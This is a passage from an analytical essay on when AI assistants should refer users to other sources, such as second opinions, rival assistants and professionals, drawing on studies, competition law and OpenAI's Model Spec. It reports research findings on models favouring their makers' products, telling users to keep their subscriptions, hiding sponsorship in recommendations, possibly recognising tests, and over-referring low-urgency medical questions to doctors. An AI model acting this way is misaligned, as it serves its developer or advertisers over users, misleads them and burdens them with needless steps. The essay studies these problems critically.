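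It is less clear whether AI systems choose better sources than ordinary search does. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found that the sites cited in Google's AI summaries were more credible than those in the ordinary results on the same page. But Aral and colleagues found that AI search cited fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) points to emerging evidence that the summaries may use lower-quality health sources than traditional search. So the reply works when the shared source is the best one available, which someone has to keep checking.

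Even an excellent shared source depends on others. A guideline on torn cartilage summarises trials by many separate teams, and an assistant summarises the guideline. Aral and colleagues worry that if AI answers keep readers away from the sites that produce new information, those sites will no longer be able to afford to produce it. The retailer's obscure products lost market share but still sold more, because its recommendations increased total sales. Small publishers may not see a similar gain, since AI summaries appear to reduce total clicks.

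So if one guideline is clearly better than the rest, an assistant should send every knee patient to it, even though this raises the Herfindahl index. Second opinions are different, because a city may have a dozen surgeons who are about equally good. Always naming the same surgeon gives patients no better advice than varying the choice, and it lengthens that surgeon's waiting list and exposes all the patients to the same surgeon's mistakes.

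## Whether a company's assistant will name its rivals

An assistant that made referrals only for the knee patient's benefit would sometimes have to recommend a competitor of its maker. In an earlier example, asking an equally accurate rival assistant added 0.028 to the value of her decision. If the right choice is worth $50,000 more to her than the wrong one, asking the rival is worth $1,400 to her. The first assistant's maker gets none of that $1,400. If one in twenty users who try the rival switch to it for good, and each was paying the maker $240 a year, the maker loses an average of $12 in the first year for each user who tries the rival.

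The company loses no subscription by sending her to a surgeon or a guideline, since neither replaces the assistant. But an operator may have different interests from the developer. A clinic that performs knee surgery could let its assistant mention every AI system on the market without losing business, but it might lose the price of an operation whenever the assistant suggested a physiotherapist. An insurer that pays for operations might prefer the physiotherapist. The patient has to know who runs an assistant and how they make money before she can guess which source it might leave out.

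### Whose interests the assistant serves

*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, distinguishes trust in an assistant's competence from trust in its alignment with the user's values and interests. It applies the same distinction to the assistant's developer, so the knee patient has four questions to ask, two about each.

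| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant** | Does it know enough about knees? | Does it give the advice that is best for her? |
| **Developer** | Can the company build and test a reliable advisor? | Does the company want the assistant to put her first when that costs it money? |

The studies in which AI systems outperformed physicians help answer questions about competence, but they don't show whose interests an assistant serves. Manzini and colleagues imagine a user who thinks of her assistant as a trusted friend who books holidays to suit her, when its developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that paid for privileged access. If the assistant were excellent at booking holidays, this bias would be harder to notice.

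A user can't easily check a developer's motives because she doesn't know what it trained the assistant to do. Manzini and colleagues draw on philosophers who distinguish trust from confidence. A patient who knows nothing about the motives of a hospital's staff can still be confident in the hospital because of professional standards and the law. On this view, people should rely on such assurances when the other party may have competing interests. The researchers therefore want evidence from the assistant's design, the company's practices and outside oversight. They also warn that people who distrust a company without good reason may miss out on a useful assistant.

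### Whether models favour their makers

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts meant to provoke manipulative behaviour. One category was brand bias, in which a model makes its developer's products seem better. The average rate was 29 percent, ranging from 1 percent for Mistral 7B to 64 percent for GPT-4. Another category, user retention, averaged 77 percent. It measures whether a chatbot tries to befriend the user, for example by answering as if it were human, not whether it discourages her from going elsewhere. The models are now old and the prompts were adversarial, so these figures don't show how often people encounter such behaviour today.

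*How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) tested 102 models in autumn 2026 by asking them to recommend brands in 42 categories. When the category was AI assistants, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92 percent of their answers, while other companies' models named it in 15 percent. If Claude were the best assistant, Anthropic's models would be right to recommend it, but other companies' models would probably recommend it more often too. Models did not favour all of their own company's products. Google's models recommended Google's search engine and Chrome less often than other companies' models did. The questions were short and gave no personal details, so a user who explained what she needed might get a different recommendation.

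The knee patient might instead ask about something her assistant's developer has done wrong. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other AI models scored how favourable the replies were. A company's *partiality* is how much more favourable its models are when discussing stories about that company than when discussing other stories, after allowing for differences between stories. For example, if most models score 0.4 on every story, but Grok scores 0.5 on stories about its developer, xAI, and 0.4 on the rest, xAI's partiality is 0.1.

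The partiality score was 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. The maximum is 1, which a model could reach only by praising its own company and condemning every other in all its answers. Finke and Casper found no significant partiality for Google, Meta or Alibaba. At each of the four companies with partial models, the newest model was the least partial. The developers may have reduced the problem, or the newer models may be better at recognising a test.

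Some replies came close to discouraging a user from leaving. One prompt described a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem, and asked whether the user should change how they dealt with the company. Claude Opus 4.7 recommended changing nothing significant and added, "Keep your subscription." Asked a similar question about a story critical of OpenAI, GPT-5.5 advised the user not to "materially reduce your use of OpenAI because of this." Finke and Casper chose these examples because they were unusually favourable, so they don't show how common the problem is.

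A rival's assistant may be a better check on this kind of bias than on medical errors. Two assistants trained on the same literature may make the same mistake about cartilage, but xAI has no interest in protecting Anthropic's reputation. Finke and Casper suggest that journalists and researchers working on politically sensitive topics use systems from more than one company, or none.

Bias can also affect which sources an assistant recommends. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for research papers to help them choose between an interesting job and a better-paid but duller one. One paper that Claude Fable 5 cited argues that workers can reshape their jobs to make them more meaningful, which makes the duller job look better. Claude cited it in 50 percent of its answers when Anthropic was offering the duller job, but in only 15 percent when the user was thinking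 of leaving Anthropic. A user who saw only one answer could not have noticed the difference, and every paper on the list might have been worth reading.

Claude Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 55 percent of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, while most other models almost never did. OpenAI's models showed no bias towards their maker on this task, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google. Betley and colleagues warn against using the results to rank companies because they developed most of their tests on Claude models first, which makes Claude look worse by comparison.

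An assistant can also tie a user to its maker through the work it does for her. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, asked models to write programs that needed an outside service that several companies offered, such as data storage. They compared how often each model chose services from its own developer or a close partner with how often three unaffiliated models chose them. Six of the ten affiliated models showed a significant preference, of up to 18.8 percentage points. When models built whole projects as agents, the gap reached 39.2 points. In the strongest case, after an agent chose its affiliated company's service for the first file, that company's services also appeared in 90.3 percent of later files that didn't depend on the first choice. If the patient had an agent build her an app to record her exercises, she could find it hard to switch to another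 company even though the agent had never criticized a rival.

### Where the bias comes from

Finke and Casper consider three explanations for the partiality they found. A company may have deliberately trained its models to protect its reputation. It may have done so by accident, for example by training them on documents in which employees wrote warmly about their employer. Or a model may have developed the goal by itself. Their experiment can't distinguish between them.

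Parikh's work makes the accidental one more plausible. He examined three series of open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The models' preference for the brands that AI models generally recommend grew by 11 to 24 percentage points during the stage that teaches a model which of two answers is better, yet the training examples for that stage contained almost no brands. In one series, GPT-4o had judged which answers were better, and the model's choices moved towards the brands GPT-4o recommends. A developer could therefore give its model commercial preferences unintentionally, and some might come from another company's model.

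The name a model is given may also matter. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) told some models their true identities and gave others false ones. The models consistently favoured the identity they were given. If this carries over to ordinary products, a general-purpose model that a clinic renames after itself may favour the clinic even if the clinic never asked it to.

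### Preferring its own work

A model may also overrate its own answers for reasons unrelated to money. Lehr and colleagues mention the possibility that models prefer familiar text. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) had Claude 3.5 Haiku compare its own answers with those of a Llama model. Excluding ties, Claude judged its own answer better 96.6 percent of the time, compared with 88.0 percent under the reference judgments. The paper treats this only as a sign of possible bias, because Claude's verdict often changed when the two answers swapped places.

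Betley and colleagues separated the effect of a company's name from the effect of familiar text. They gave coding agents sets of four answers, all written by the same model but randomly labelled as the work of different models. An unbiased judge would have chosen each label 25 percent of the time. On a set of mathematics questions, Anthropic's agent chose answers labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37 percent of cases and answers labelled GPT-4o in 26 percent. OpenAI's agent favoured the GPT-4o label on one set of questions but not on the other.

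The two biases could affect the knee patient differently. If she shows her assistant a surgeon's letter that contradicts its advice, it may favor its own advice even though its developer has nothing to gain. If she shows it a rival assistant's answer, it may also rate that answer lower because of the rival's name. She could remove the name, but the assistant might still prefer its own wording, so it would be better to have someone else compare the two answers.

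### Advertising

Advertising gives a company a direct reason to recommend one source over another. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reviewed the official policies of major assistants as of May 2026. ChatGPT could show advertisements below its responses to eligible users of its Free and Go plans. Companies generally kept advertising to clearly labelled sponsored units. The review found no official documentation of paid advertising inside several other assistants, including the Gemini app and Grok.

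A labelled advertisement below an answer does much less harm than an answer written to please the advertiser. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the second case in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* by having models act as travel assistants for a company that earned commission from certain airlines, and suggesting that the models prioritise those airlines. Users asked for help choosing between two flights, and the sponsored one was nearly twice as expensive. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83 percent of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 37 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus 28 percent.

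In another test, the user had already chosen an unsponsored flight. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored alternative, and when they did, they concealed the sponsorship about 65 percent of the time on average. The researchers found no false statements about prices or flight times. They note that US rules against deceptive advertising can cover rankings that look objective but depend on payment.

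These results complicate the case for plural sourcing, because a paid suggestion can look just like a helpful referral. "You might also ask the Riverside Clinic" could be either good advice for the knee patient or an advertisement. If users get used to assistants suggesting other sources, those suggestions become more valuable to advertisers. Wu and colleagues also found a commercial form of over-referral, in which some models solved a user's math problem and then recommended a sponsored tutoring service the user no longer needed.

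Users may have some defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reran sponsorship experiments on twelve models and found that a short request from the user removed the bias towards sponsored products in all of them, except when the sponsored products were harmful. The defence also depends on users suspecting a problem, and worse answers are unlikely to alert them. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), instructing a chatbot to include advertisements lowered its scores by only about 2 percent on some benchmarks.

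### What competition law says about favouring oneself

Regulators have dealt with similar conflicts in web search. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion because Google, which dominated general search, displayed its own price-comparison service prominently while its algorithms pushed competing services far down the results. This is *self-preferencing*, in which a firm favours its own products where it also ranks or recommends those of rivals. The EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024, but it did not hold that a dominant company breaks the law every time it favours itself. Regulators have to show that the conduct harms competition in each case.

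The EU's Digital Markets Act is stricter towards "gatekeepers", the large companies that the Commission designates for particular services. Article 6(5), which Finke and Casper cite as a model of neutrality, forbids a gatekeeper from ranking its own products more favourably than similar products from others. The act can apply to virtual assistants as well as search engines, and its definition of ranking covers cases where the user sees only one result. A designated assistant that always answered "Which AI should I ask about my knee?" with its own name could therefore break the rule. But the rule applies only to designated services, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the first six gatekeepers, named in 2023. Finke and Casper also mention a California proposal, announced in March 2026, to stop large technology companies from favouring their own products on their platforms.

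Other cases concern *defaults*, the services people get if they change nothing. In 2024, a US federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying companies such as Apple to make its search engine the default. Google spent more than $26 billion on such payments in 2021. In September 2025, the court barred Google from making exclusive distribution contracts for its search engine, and extended the ban to its Gemini app so that Google couldn't repeat the strategy with AI. It also ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but let it keep its Chrome browser and continue paying for default placement. Google has appealed.

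A default matters to the knee patient because it may determine which assistant she asks first. Regulators sometimes require a *choice screen*, which lists competing services for the user to choose from. The Digital Markets Act requires these for certain gatekeeper services, which can include virtual assistants, while the US court declined to impose them on Google. A choice screen might lead her to a better assistant, but she would normally see it only once, when setting up a device, and pick a single service, so she could still end up with a sole source.

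### Using more than one assistant

Competition is easier when people *multi-home*, or use several competing services for the same purpose, because a new company can then win some of their questions without persuading them to leave their current assistant. Pew's figures from February 2026 allow a rough estimate of how many Americans could do this. If the 44 percent of adults who used ChatGPT and the 24 percent who used Gemini are all among the 49 percent who used chatbots, at least 44 + 24 − 49 = 19 percent of adults used both. That is about two in five chatbot users, and the share who use more than one chatbot is probably higher, since some people combine other products.

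Someone might use one assistant to write emails at work and another to ask about her knee at home. Still, many people could follow a suggestion to ask a rival assistant without installing anything or learning a new product.

Companies can make it harder for people to use several assistants by controlling where assistants are available. Meta changed WhatsApp's terms, and regulators feared that Meta's chatbot would become the only one available there. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that Meta then offered to let competitors in for a fee, which the European Commission considered too high for them to sustain. On June 9, 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access while it investigates. Meta had five working days to comply, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026).

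The order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, and Meta could face fines of up to 10 percent of its annual revenue if it disobeys. Meta said it would appeal and argued that the Commission was letting some of the world's largest companies use a paid service for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. The order could let a patient who does everything through WhatsApp ask a second assistant as easily as she messages another contact, but it doesn't require Meta's assistant to tell her that other assistants are available.

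### Why fair ranking doesn't require referrals

A rule against biased ranking applies when a company ranks things. A fair answer may have to include competitors if the patient asks which assistant is best, but an assistant that only answers her question about whether to have surgery hasn't ranked anyone. The Google Shopping decision likewise required Google to treat competing services equally when it displayed its own, but didn't require it to advise every shopper to look elsewhere. US law gives even less support for a duty to send users to competitors. In a 2004 case about Verizon's telephone network, the Supreme Court held that even a monopolist generally has no duty to help its competitors.

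Competition law is also designed to protect markets, and its strictest rules apply to companies with a lot of market power. A small company's assistant that dismissed every rival would probably harm competition too little to interest a regulator, but it could mislead the patient just as badly as a large company's. A market could also have ten assistants, low prices and no self-preferencing while all ten made the same mistake about her knee. Rules against deceiving consumers fit her situation better because they apply to companies of any size, but they would mainly help if the assistant misled her, and leaving out a rival is seldom enough to count as deception.

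Companies might try to solve the problem by agreeing to recommend one another, but such an agreement could be illegal. Suppose the two largest developers agreed that one would send its users to the other for medical questions and receive the legal questions in return. Each would have less reason to improve where it no longer had to compete, which is why both EU and US law treat agreements to divide a market as serious violations. Even a promise to mention each other's assistants in every answer could shut out a smaller company whose assistant gave better answers to questions about knees.

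A company avoids most of this risk if it decides on its own to let its assistant name rivals and chooses them by merit. It could rely on an independent comparison of how well assistants answer medical questions, as long as the comparison is open to every developer and nobody can pay for a better ranking. Each suggestion would still cost the company $12, with no assurance that its competitors would accept the same cost. The company is therefore more likely to let its assistant answer honestly when a patient asks about rivals than to have it mention them unprompted.

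## How the behaviour could be written into an assistant's rules

A company that wanted its assistant to make good referrals, even somewhat against the company's own interests, could write this into the rules it trains the assistant to follow. OpenAI publishes such rules in a document called the Model Spec, and parts of it already affect when ChatGPT would send the knee patient elsewhere. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that people need to understand how and why an AI treats them as it does, so that they can question it. If the rules were public, a patient whose assistant never mentioned physiotherapists could check whether the company intended that.

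### What OpenAI's 2025 rules covered

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. System rules come next, and only OpenAI can change them. Instructions from operators (OpenAI calls them developers) rank third, followed by instructions from users. Guidelines rank lowest, and the assistant can drop them if the context suggests that the user wouldn't want them.

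One root rule, "No other objectives", forbids the assistant from pursuing revenue or extra sales for OpenAI or any other maker of language models. In OpenAI's example, a user on the free plan wants coding hints and help with emails, and is thinking about upgrading but has little money. A good reply compares the plans and adds that the free one may be enough, while a bad reply tells the user to upgrade.

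By the same rule, ChatGPT may not keep quiet about a better rival in order to save OpenAI a subscription. But the patient couldn't tell from one answer why ChatGPT kept quiet, and the rule doesn't require it to mention the rival. The rule also might not remove a brand bias that a model picked up in training without pursuing any goal. It doesn't cover the operator's revenue either, so a clinic could still instruct its assistant to sell operations.

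Another root rule, "Respect real-world ties", concerns the other people in a user's life. In one example, a user is thinking about not talking to their friends anymore because the friends never understand. A good reply suggests telling the friends how this feels, or talking to someone else the user trusts. A bad reply encourages the user to focus on "what you already have here with me". When a user asks whether to end a relationship, the assistant should ask what has changed and leave the decision to the user. OpenAI wrote this passage mainly about companionship. It would stop an assistant from drawing the knee patient away from a sister who wants to talk about the operation, but it gives no guidance on when to suggest another surgeon.

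OpenAI's closest thing to a referral rule is "Provide information without giving regulated advice". On medical, legal and financial questions, the assistant should inform the user without giving definitive advice. It should also add a short disclaimer, a suggestion to see a licensed professional, or both. OpenAI comments that "the user should not rely solely on the model response" in such situations, so it evidently doesn't want ChatGPT to be the user's sole source on them.

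However, this rule withholds the verdict she asked for and allows a very general referral. In the sample answer about buying a company's shares, the assistant suggests "a licensed financial professional" but not what to ask one. The medical sample is better because the user learns when the referral is worth following. The assistant explains the most likely cause of the user's dizziness on standing up, then says to see a doctor if the symptoms are sudden, frequent or severe.

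OpenAI also adjusted referrals to the stakes. If a user on a video call points at a chainsaw and asks how it works, the assistant should recommend professional guidance. If the user asks about chopping vegetables, OpenAI counts the same reply as a violation because it gives no help. The approved reply first tells the user that their grip looks a little loose, then suggests a short video on knife handling.

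Operators can restrict referrals. For example, a shop called Acme tells its assistant not to bring up other shops. If a customer asks about them, the assistant is to steer the conversation back to Acme's products without disparaging the competitors. OpenAI approves of the assistant following these instructions. It gives operators wide latitude because it trusts that those who restrict their users too much "will be less competitive in an open market".

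This is reasonable for a shop, since customers know other shops exist. A patient using a surgical clinic's assistant may not know that physiotherapy could work for her. She has some protection under another passage, which says the assistant may not silently apply operator instructions that materially change an answer in a way that misleads the user. An assistant restricted to metric units, for example, should say it can't answer in miles before giving the distance in kilometres. The clinic's assistant should likewise say it can discuss only the clinic's treatments. But OpenAI made an exception for instructions that an operator explicitly marks as confidential, so the clinic might be able to hide the restriction.

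### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values on October 29, 2026. One is facilitating human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* states that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address. Those instructions often don't address whether to suggest a second opinion.

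日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report comparing the new edition with the previous one, describes the new principle on agency in more detail. If a user's request conflicts with their stated goal of learning a skill, the model should briefly explain the trade-off, without lecturing, and let the user choose between having the model do the task and working on it together. Where this fits the user's goals, the model should also encourage contact with the people around them rather than replace those relationships.

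Under the value of care, the model should follow the social and professional norms of the setting. If several approaches are reasonable and the user would probably want to compare them, it should briefly explain the important trade-offs. The knee patient would probably want to compare surgery with physiotherapy, so this rule comes close to requiring a clinic's assistant to mention both, though the comparison would still come from one advisor.

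None of these changes is a rule about second opinions, but they make one easier to add. A section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which OpenAI added in August 2026 according to its *Model Release Notes*, also helps. An assistant that tells the patient it cannot examine her knee has already given her a reason to see someone who can.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules remain defaults that users and operators can change, and that OpenAI admits its models don't fully follow them yet. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A rule on referrals would have the same weakness if its only examples were chest pain and blisters. It would also need a harder example, such as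 a patient whose nearest knee surgeon is three hours away.

### What professionals owe their clients

Doctors, lawyers and financial advisers have had rules about this for much longer. Under the American Medical Association's ethics code, a physician should base a referral on the patient's medical needs, send her only to people with the right skills, explain the reason, and assure her that she may seek a second opinion or choose someone else. A physician may not drop a patient solely because she went to someone the physician hadn't recommended. The association also considers it unethical to take payment for referrals. The equivalent for an assistant would be to label any paid suggestion as an advertisement.

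The American Bar Association's model rules, which most US states have adopted in some form, require lawyers to be competent in the matters they take on. A lawyer who lacks the necessary knowledge may still take the client if she studies the subject or brings in a lawyer who already knows it. An assistant can likewise look up a guideline, but reading won't enable it to examine a patient's knee.

The rules are stricter when a lawyer's own interests are involved. If there is a significant risk that those interests will limit her work for a client, she generally needs the client's informed consent in writing. If she wants to do business with the client, she must also recommend in writing that the client consult an independent lawyer, and allow reasonable time for it. An assistant comparing its maker's product with a rival's has a similar conflict of interest, which is a good reason to disclose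 it and suggest an outside comparison.

Under UK financial regulation, an independent adviser must assess a sufficiently diverse range of products from different providers. A restricted adviser may consider only certain products or providers, but must tell clients so and can't claim to be independent. If nothing in the restricted range suits a client, the adviser may not recommend the closest match. Neither kind of adviser has to send clients to a competitor. Equivalent rules for the surgical clinic's assistant would require it to say at the start that it covers only the clinic's own treatments, and forbid it from recommending an operation merely because it has nothing else to offer.

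Disclosing an incentive protects people less than they might expect. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisors, some of whom earned more when the estimates were too high. Those advisors exaggerated more when the people they advised knew about the incentive, and those people didn't discount the advice enough. An AI system may not react to disclosure as those advisors did, but its users could still discount its advice too little. So the clinic's assistant should also tell the patient where she can ask about the treatments it leaves out.

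### When a second source can be dropped

Utah is testing a way to reduce, in stages, human review of an AI system. On October 5, 2026, the state began a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI system issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

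If the physician finds no serious mistakes among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. After 500 patients without a serious mistake, that upper limit falls to about 0.6 percent. That may be enough for a cream that a patient can stop using, but a regulator might want a longer record for an operation that nobody can undo.

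A developer could reduce referrals in a similar way. In the earlier example with the scan, the second advisor's opinion stops being useful once the assistant is right more than about 93 percent of the time, because the knee patient should then follow the assistant even when the two disagree. Suppose independent doctors examine 100 patients with torn cartilage and find that the assistant was wrong about at most two. An assistant that was only 93 percent accurate would have less than a 3 percent chance of making so few errors. The developer could then reasonably stop suggesting that advisor to similar patients, while doctors continued to check a sample of them.

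A developer would need to change some details of the pilot. In Utah the physician's review takes none of the patient's time, whereas a referral does, so the developer should try to collect the evidence without referring every user. The physician should also form an opinion before seeing the AI's choice. Because a new version of a model may make different mistakes, the count should restart after a major update. The developer would also need a separate record for each kind of question, since 500 good answers about acne show very little about how well the model answers questions about knees.

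### A candidate rule

These considerations can go into a single inequality. Let *S* be how much more the right decision is worth to the user than the wrong one, and *u* the chance that the assistant's answer is wrong. Let *d* be the share of wrong answers that the other source would lead her to correct, and *h* the share of right answers that it would lead her to abandon. If *C* is everything the referral costs her, including any further tests, the assistant should make it when

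*S* × (*ud* − (1 − *u*)*h*) > *C*.

Independence raises *d*, because a source that repeats the assistant's mistakes corrects none of them. Access mostly affects *C*, through fees, travel and waiting, but if she can't reach the source at all, *d* is zero. The term with *h* matters too, because in the film-review experiment people abandoned enough right answers to cancel out the mistakes they corrected.

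An assistant can't measure most of these quantities precisely. It can often tell a large one from a small one, however, and a written rule could ask for that much:

> Answer the question first. Then suggest an outside source if it is likely to improve the user's decision enough to justify the money, time and effort involved. Consider how much depends on the decision, how likely your answer is to be wrong, whether the source could catch your mistake, and whether the user can reach it. Name the source, or the kind of person if you don't know a particular one, and say what to ask. Ignore any effect on the revenue of your developer or operator. If the user declines, drop the subject unless something important changes.

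In OpenAI's scheme, this rule would fit best at the user level, where a user can switch it off by asking. If it were a guideline, the assistant could drop it too easily, by inferring from a user's short messages that she didn't want to hear about other sources. OpenAI treats objectivity similarly in the 2026 edition. According to Newsroom America, users can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it thinks they want to hear it.

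### The rule in four cases

With the earlier figures for the knee, catching the assistant's mistakes is worth $3,500 to the patient (7 percent of $50,000), and scans cost her $2,550 on average. That leaves $950 to cover the second advisor's fee and the wait, so the assistant should suggest a second opinion if she can get one soon and cheaply.

The assistant might first ask whether her knee locks, because the answer could change its advice. It would then recommend surgery or physiotherapy and say how sure it is. If it recommended surgery, it could suggest she see a physiotherapist, or a surgeon who won't be performing the operation, and give her a question to ask: "Does this kind of tear usually settle without surgery, and is there anything about my knee that makes it different?" It should advise her to get that person's opinion before she mentions the assistant's, and tell her that a scan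 is the next step if the two opinions differ. If she can't afford the appointment, it should look for a free clinic instead of repeating the suggestion.

Someone cooking dinner asks how many millilitres are in a teaspoon (about five). If a mistake would cost a dollar and the assistant gets such questions wrong one time in a thousand, even a perfect second source is worth only a tenth of a cent, so the assistant should just answer. But if the same person is measuring medicine for a small child, a mistake could do much more harm and a good check is close at hand, so the assistant should suggest using the syringe that came with the bottle and asking a pharmacist if the dose on the label is unclear.

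The patient asks a contested moral question, whether it would be wrong to pay for private surgery and skip a public waiting list. The inequality is less useful here because people disagree about which answers are mistaken, so *u* has no obvious value. Under the 2025 Model Spec, ChatGPT would by default describe the main views without taking a side, though the patient could ask for a different approach. OpenAI made an exception for fundamental human rights violations, such as slavery, which ChatGPT should plainly call wrong.

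Another source can still help her by raising something she hadn't considered or by arguing back. The assistant might suggest that she talk to a friend who is on the public list, or read an essay by someone who thinks private medicine is unfair. Sending her to an ethicist for a verdict would help less, because she would still be taking someone else's answer to a question about her own conduct. Part of her question is factual, though. Health economists study whether private operations lengthen the public queue, and the ordinary rule applies to that part.

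**A comparison of rival AIs.** The patient asks ChatGPT whether Claude would give her better medical advice. Because she asked, ChatGPT doesn't have to decide whether to bring up a competitor. It should say that OpenAI made it, then report the best independent evidence it has, with the date and the versions tested, or admit that it has no good evidence. In the primary-care study described earlier, Anthropic's Opus scored about ten points higher than OpenAI's GPT at choosing diagnostic tests, and ChatGPT should tell her this if it has nothing more recent.

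It could then suggest that she give Claude the same description of her knee, without ChatGPT's answer. By the earlier estimate, this is well worth a minute of her time even though the two systems share many errors. The calculation excludes any subscription OpenAI might lose, because *C* includes only the patient's costs.

### Referrals and paternalism

A critic of the rule could say that the patient is an adult who asked for an answer and already knows she can ask a surgeon. Reminding her of this can seem condescending, and if the assistant keeps doing it, she may feel that it is trying to manage her. OpenAI shares this concern and says it prefers to make as many of its rules as possible guidelines to avoid paternalism.

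Answering first removes much of the problem, because the patient can act on the answer without doing anything else. By this standard, the candidate rule is less paternalistic than OpenAI's 2025 rule on regulated advice, which requires the assistant to withhold definitive advice on the questions where people most want it. A specific referral may also give her new information. She already knew that there were other surgeons, but she may not have known that some tears settle without surgery or that locking matters.

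The assistant could still be paternalistic in deciding how much is at stake. The harm from an unnecessary operation depends partly on how much she minds scars, time off work and never running again. An assistant that guesses at this is making a judgment about her values, so it should ask when the answer would change its advice. In a similar passage from the 2026 edition, quoted by Mowshowitz, the model can raise something the user may regret and help her reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

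If she says she doesn't want another opinion, the assistant should accept this and help her prepare for the operation. Her refusal applies only to the advice she has already heard, so if she later mentions a fever and a hot, swollen knee, the assistant should tell her to get urgent care. In the 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI made trying to prevent imminent harm a root rule, which users can't override.

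The opposite case is harder. Suppose that months ago she asked her assistant never to let her agree to surgery without a second opinion, and now she tells it to book the operation. 日本時事新聞 describes a similar example from OpenAI's new set, in which a user who had asked for help avoiding impulsive orders of sweets wants to order a lava cake. OpenAI counts both placing the order without comment and refusing it as violations. The model should ask whether the user is making a deliberate exception or would like to wait a little. The knee patient's assistant could ask her the same thing once, then book the operation if she confirms that she is making an exception.

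### What an operator may switch off

If the rule were set at the user level, an operator could switch it off too. This would often do no harm. A recipe app doesn't need to suggest other recipe apps, and in one of OpenAI's examples, a cooking assistant turns away a question about sports news by saying that it specialises in cooking, so the user knows to look elsewhere.

The surgical clinic is different because its patients may mistake a restricted answer for a complete one. A reasonable compromise would let the clinic stop its assistant from recommending competitors unprompted, as Acme does, but would put a few protections at the root level. The assistant could never claim that no alternatives exist, and on medical, legal and financial questions it would have to say when the operator had limited what it could discuss. OpenAI would need to remove its exception for confidential instructions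 in these cases. The clinic could keep the wording of its instructions private, but the assistant would have to tell patients that it isn't allowed to discuss physiotherapy.

An assistant can mention that other options exist without advertising for the operator's competitors, which some operators might object to. A clinic's assistant could say, "I can only discuss treatments offered here, and a physiotherapist can tell you about others," without naming a competitor. The clinic may already owe patients more than this. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of reasonable alternatives to the treatment they recommend. A surgeon who would have to mention physiotherapy in person shouldn't be able to avoid it by having an assistant talk to the patient.

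## How the behaviour could be tested

A company that trained its assistant on the candidate rule would still need to test whether the assistant follows it. Researchers have tested assistants on related behaviour, such as recognising an emergency or leaving a major decision to the user. A model could do well on these tests and still send the knee patient to the wrong person or fail to send them to anyone.

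### Counting disclaimers

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou put 500 common medical questions to models from several companies and checked the answers for disclaimers, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice." Disclaimers appeared in 26.3 percent of answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model they tested, and in an average of 0.97 percent of answers from 2025 models. They think the decline is dangerous and want a disclaimer in every medical answer.

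They deliberately excluded advice to consult a physician from their count, so their result doesn't show that assistants have stopped sending people to doctors. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) counted that advice in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. They gave four models 227 questions that patients had asked online, and 97 percent of the 908 answers advised seeing a professional, at least if the symptoms got worse. So models can stop saying that they aren't doctors and still tell people to see one.

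They may refer patients to a doctor too often. A doctor and a psychologist judged that 77 of the 227 questions had low urgency, meaning online advice was enough as a first step. The published figures imply that at least 177 of the 308 answers to these 77 questions, or 57 percent, told the patient outright to see a doctor. Some of these referrals may still have been worthwhile, since the knee patient's question isn't urgent either.

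A disclaimer could still be useful if it appeared mainly on bad answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* checked this with ten invented eye cases. For DeepSeek R1, it found almost no correlation between how often the answers to a case carried a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful.

### Benchmarks for medical referrals

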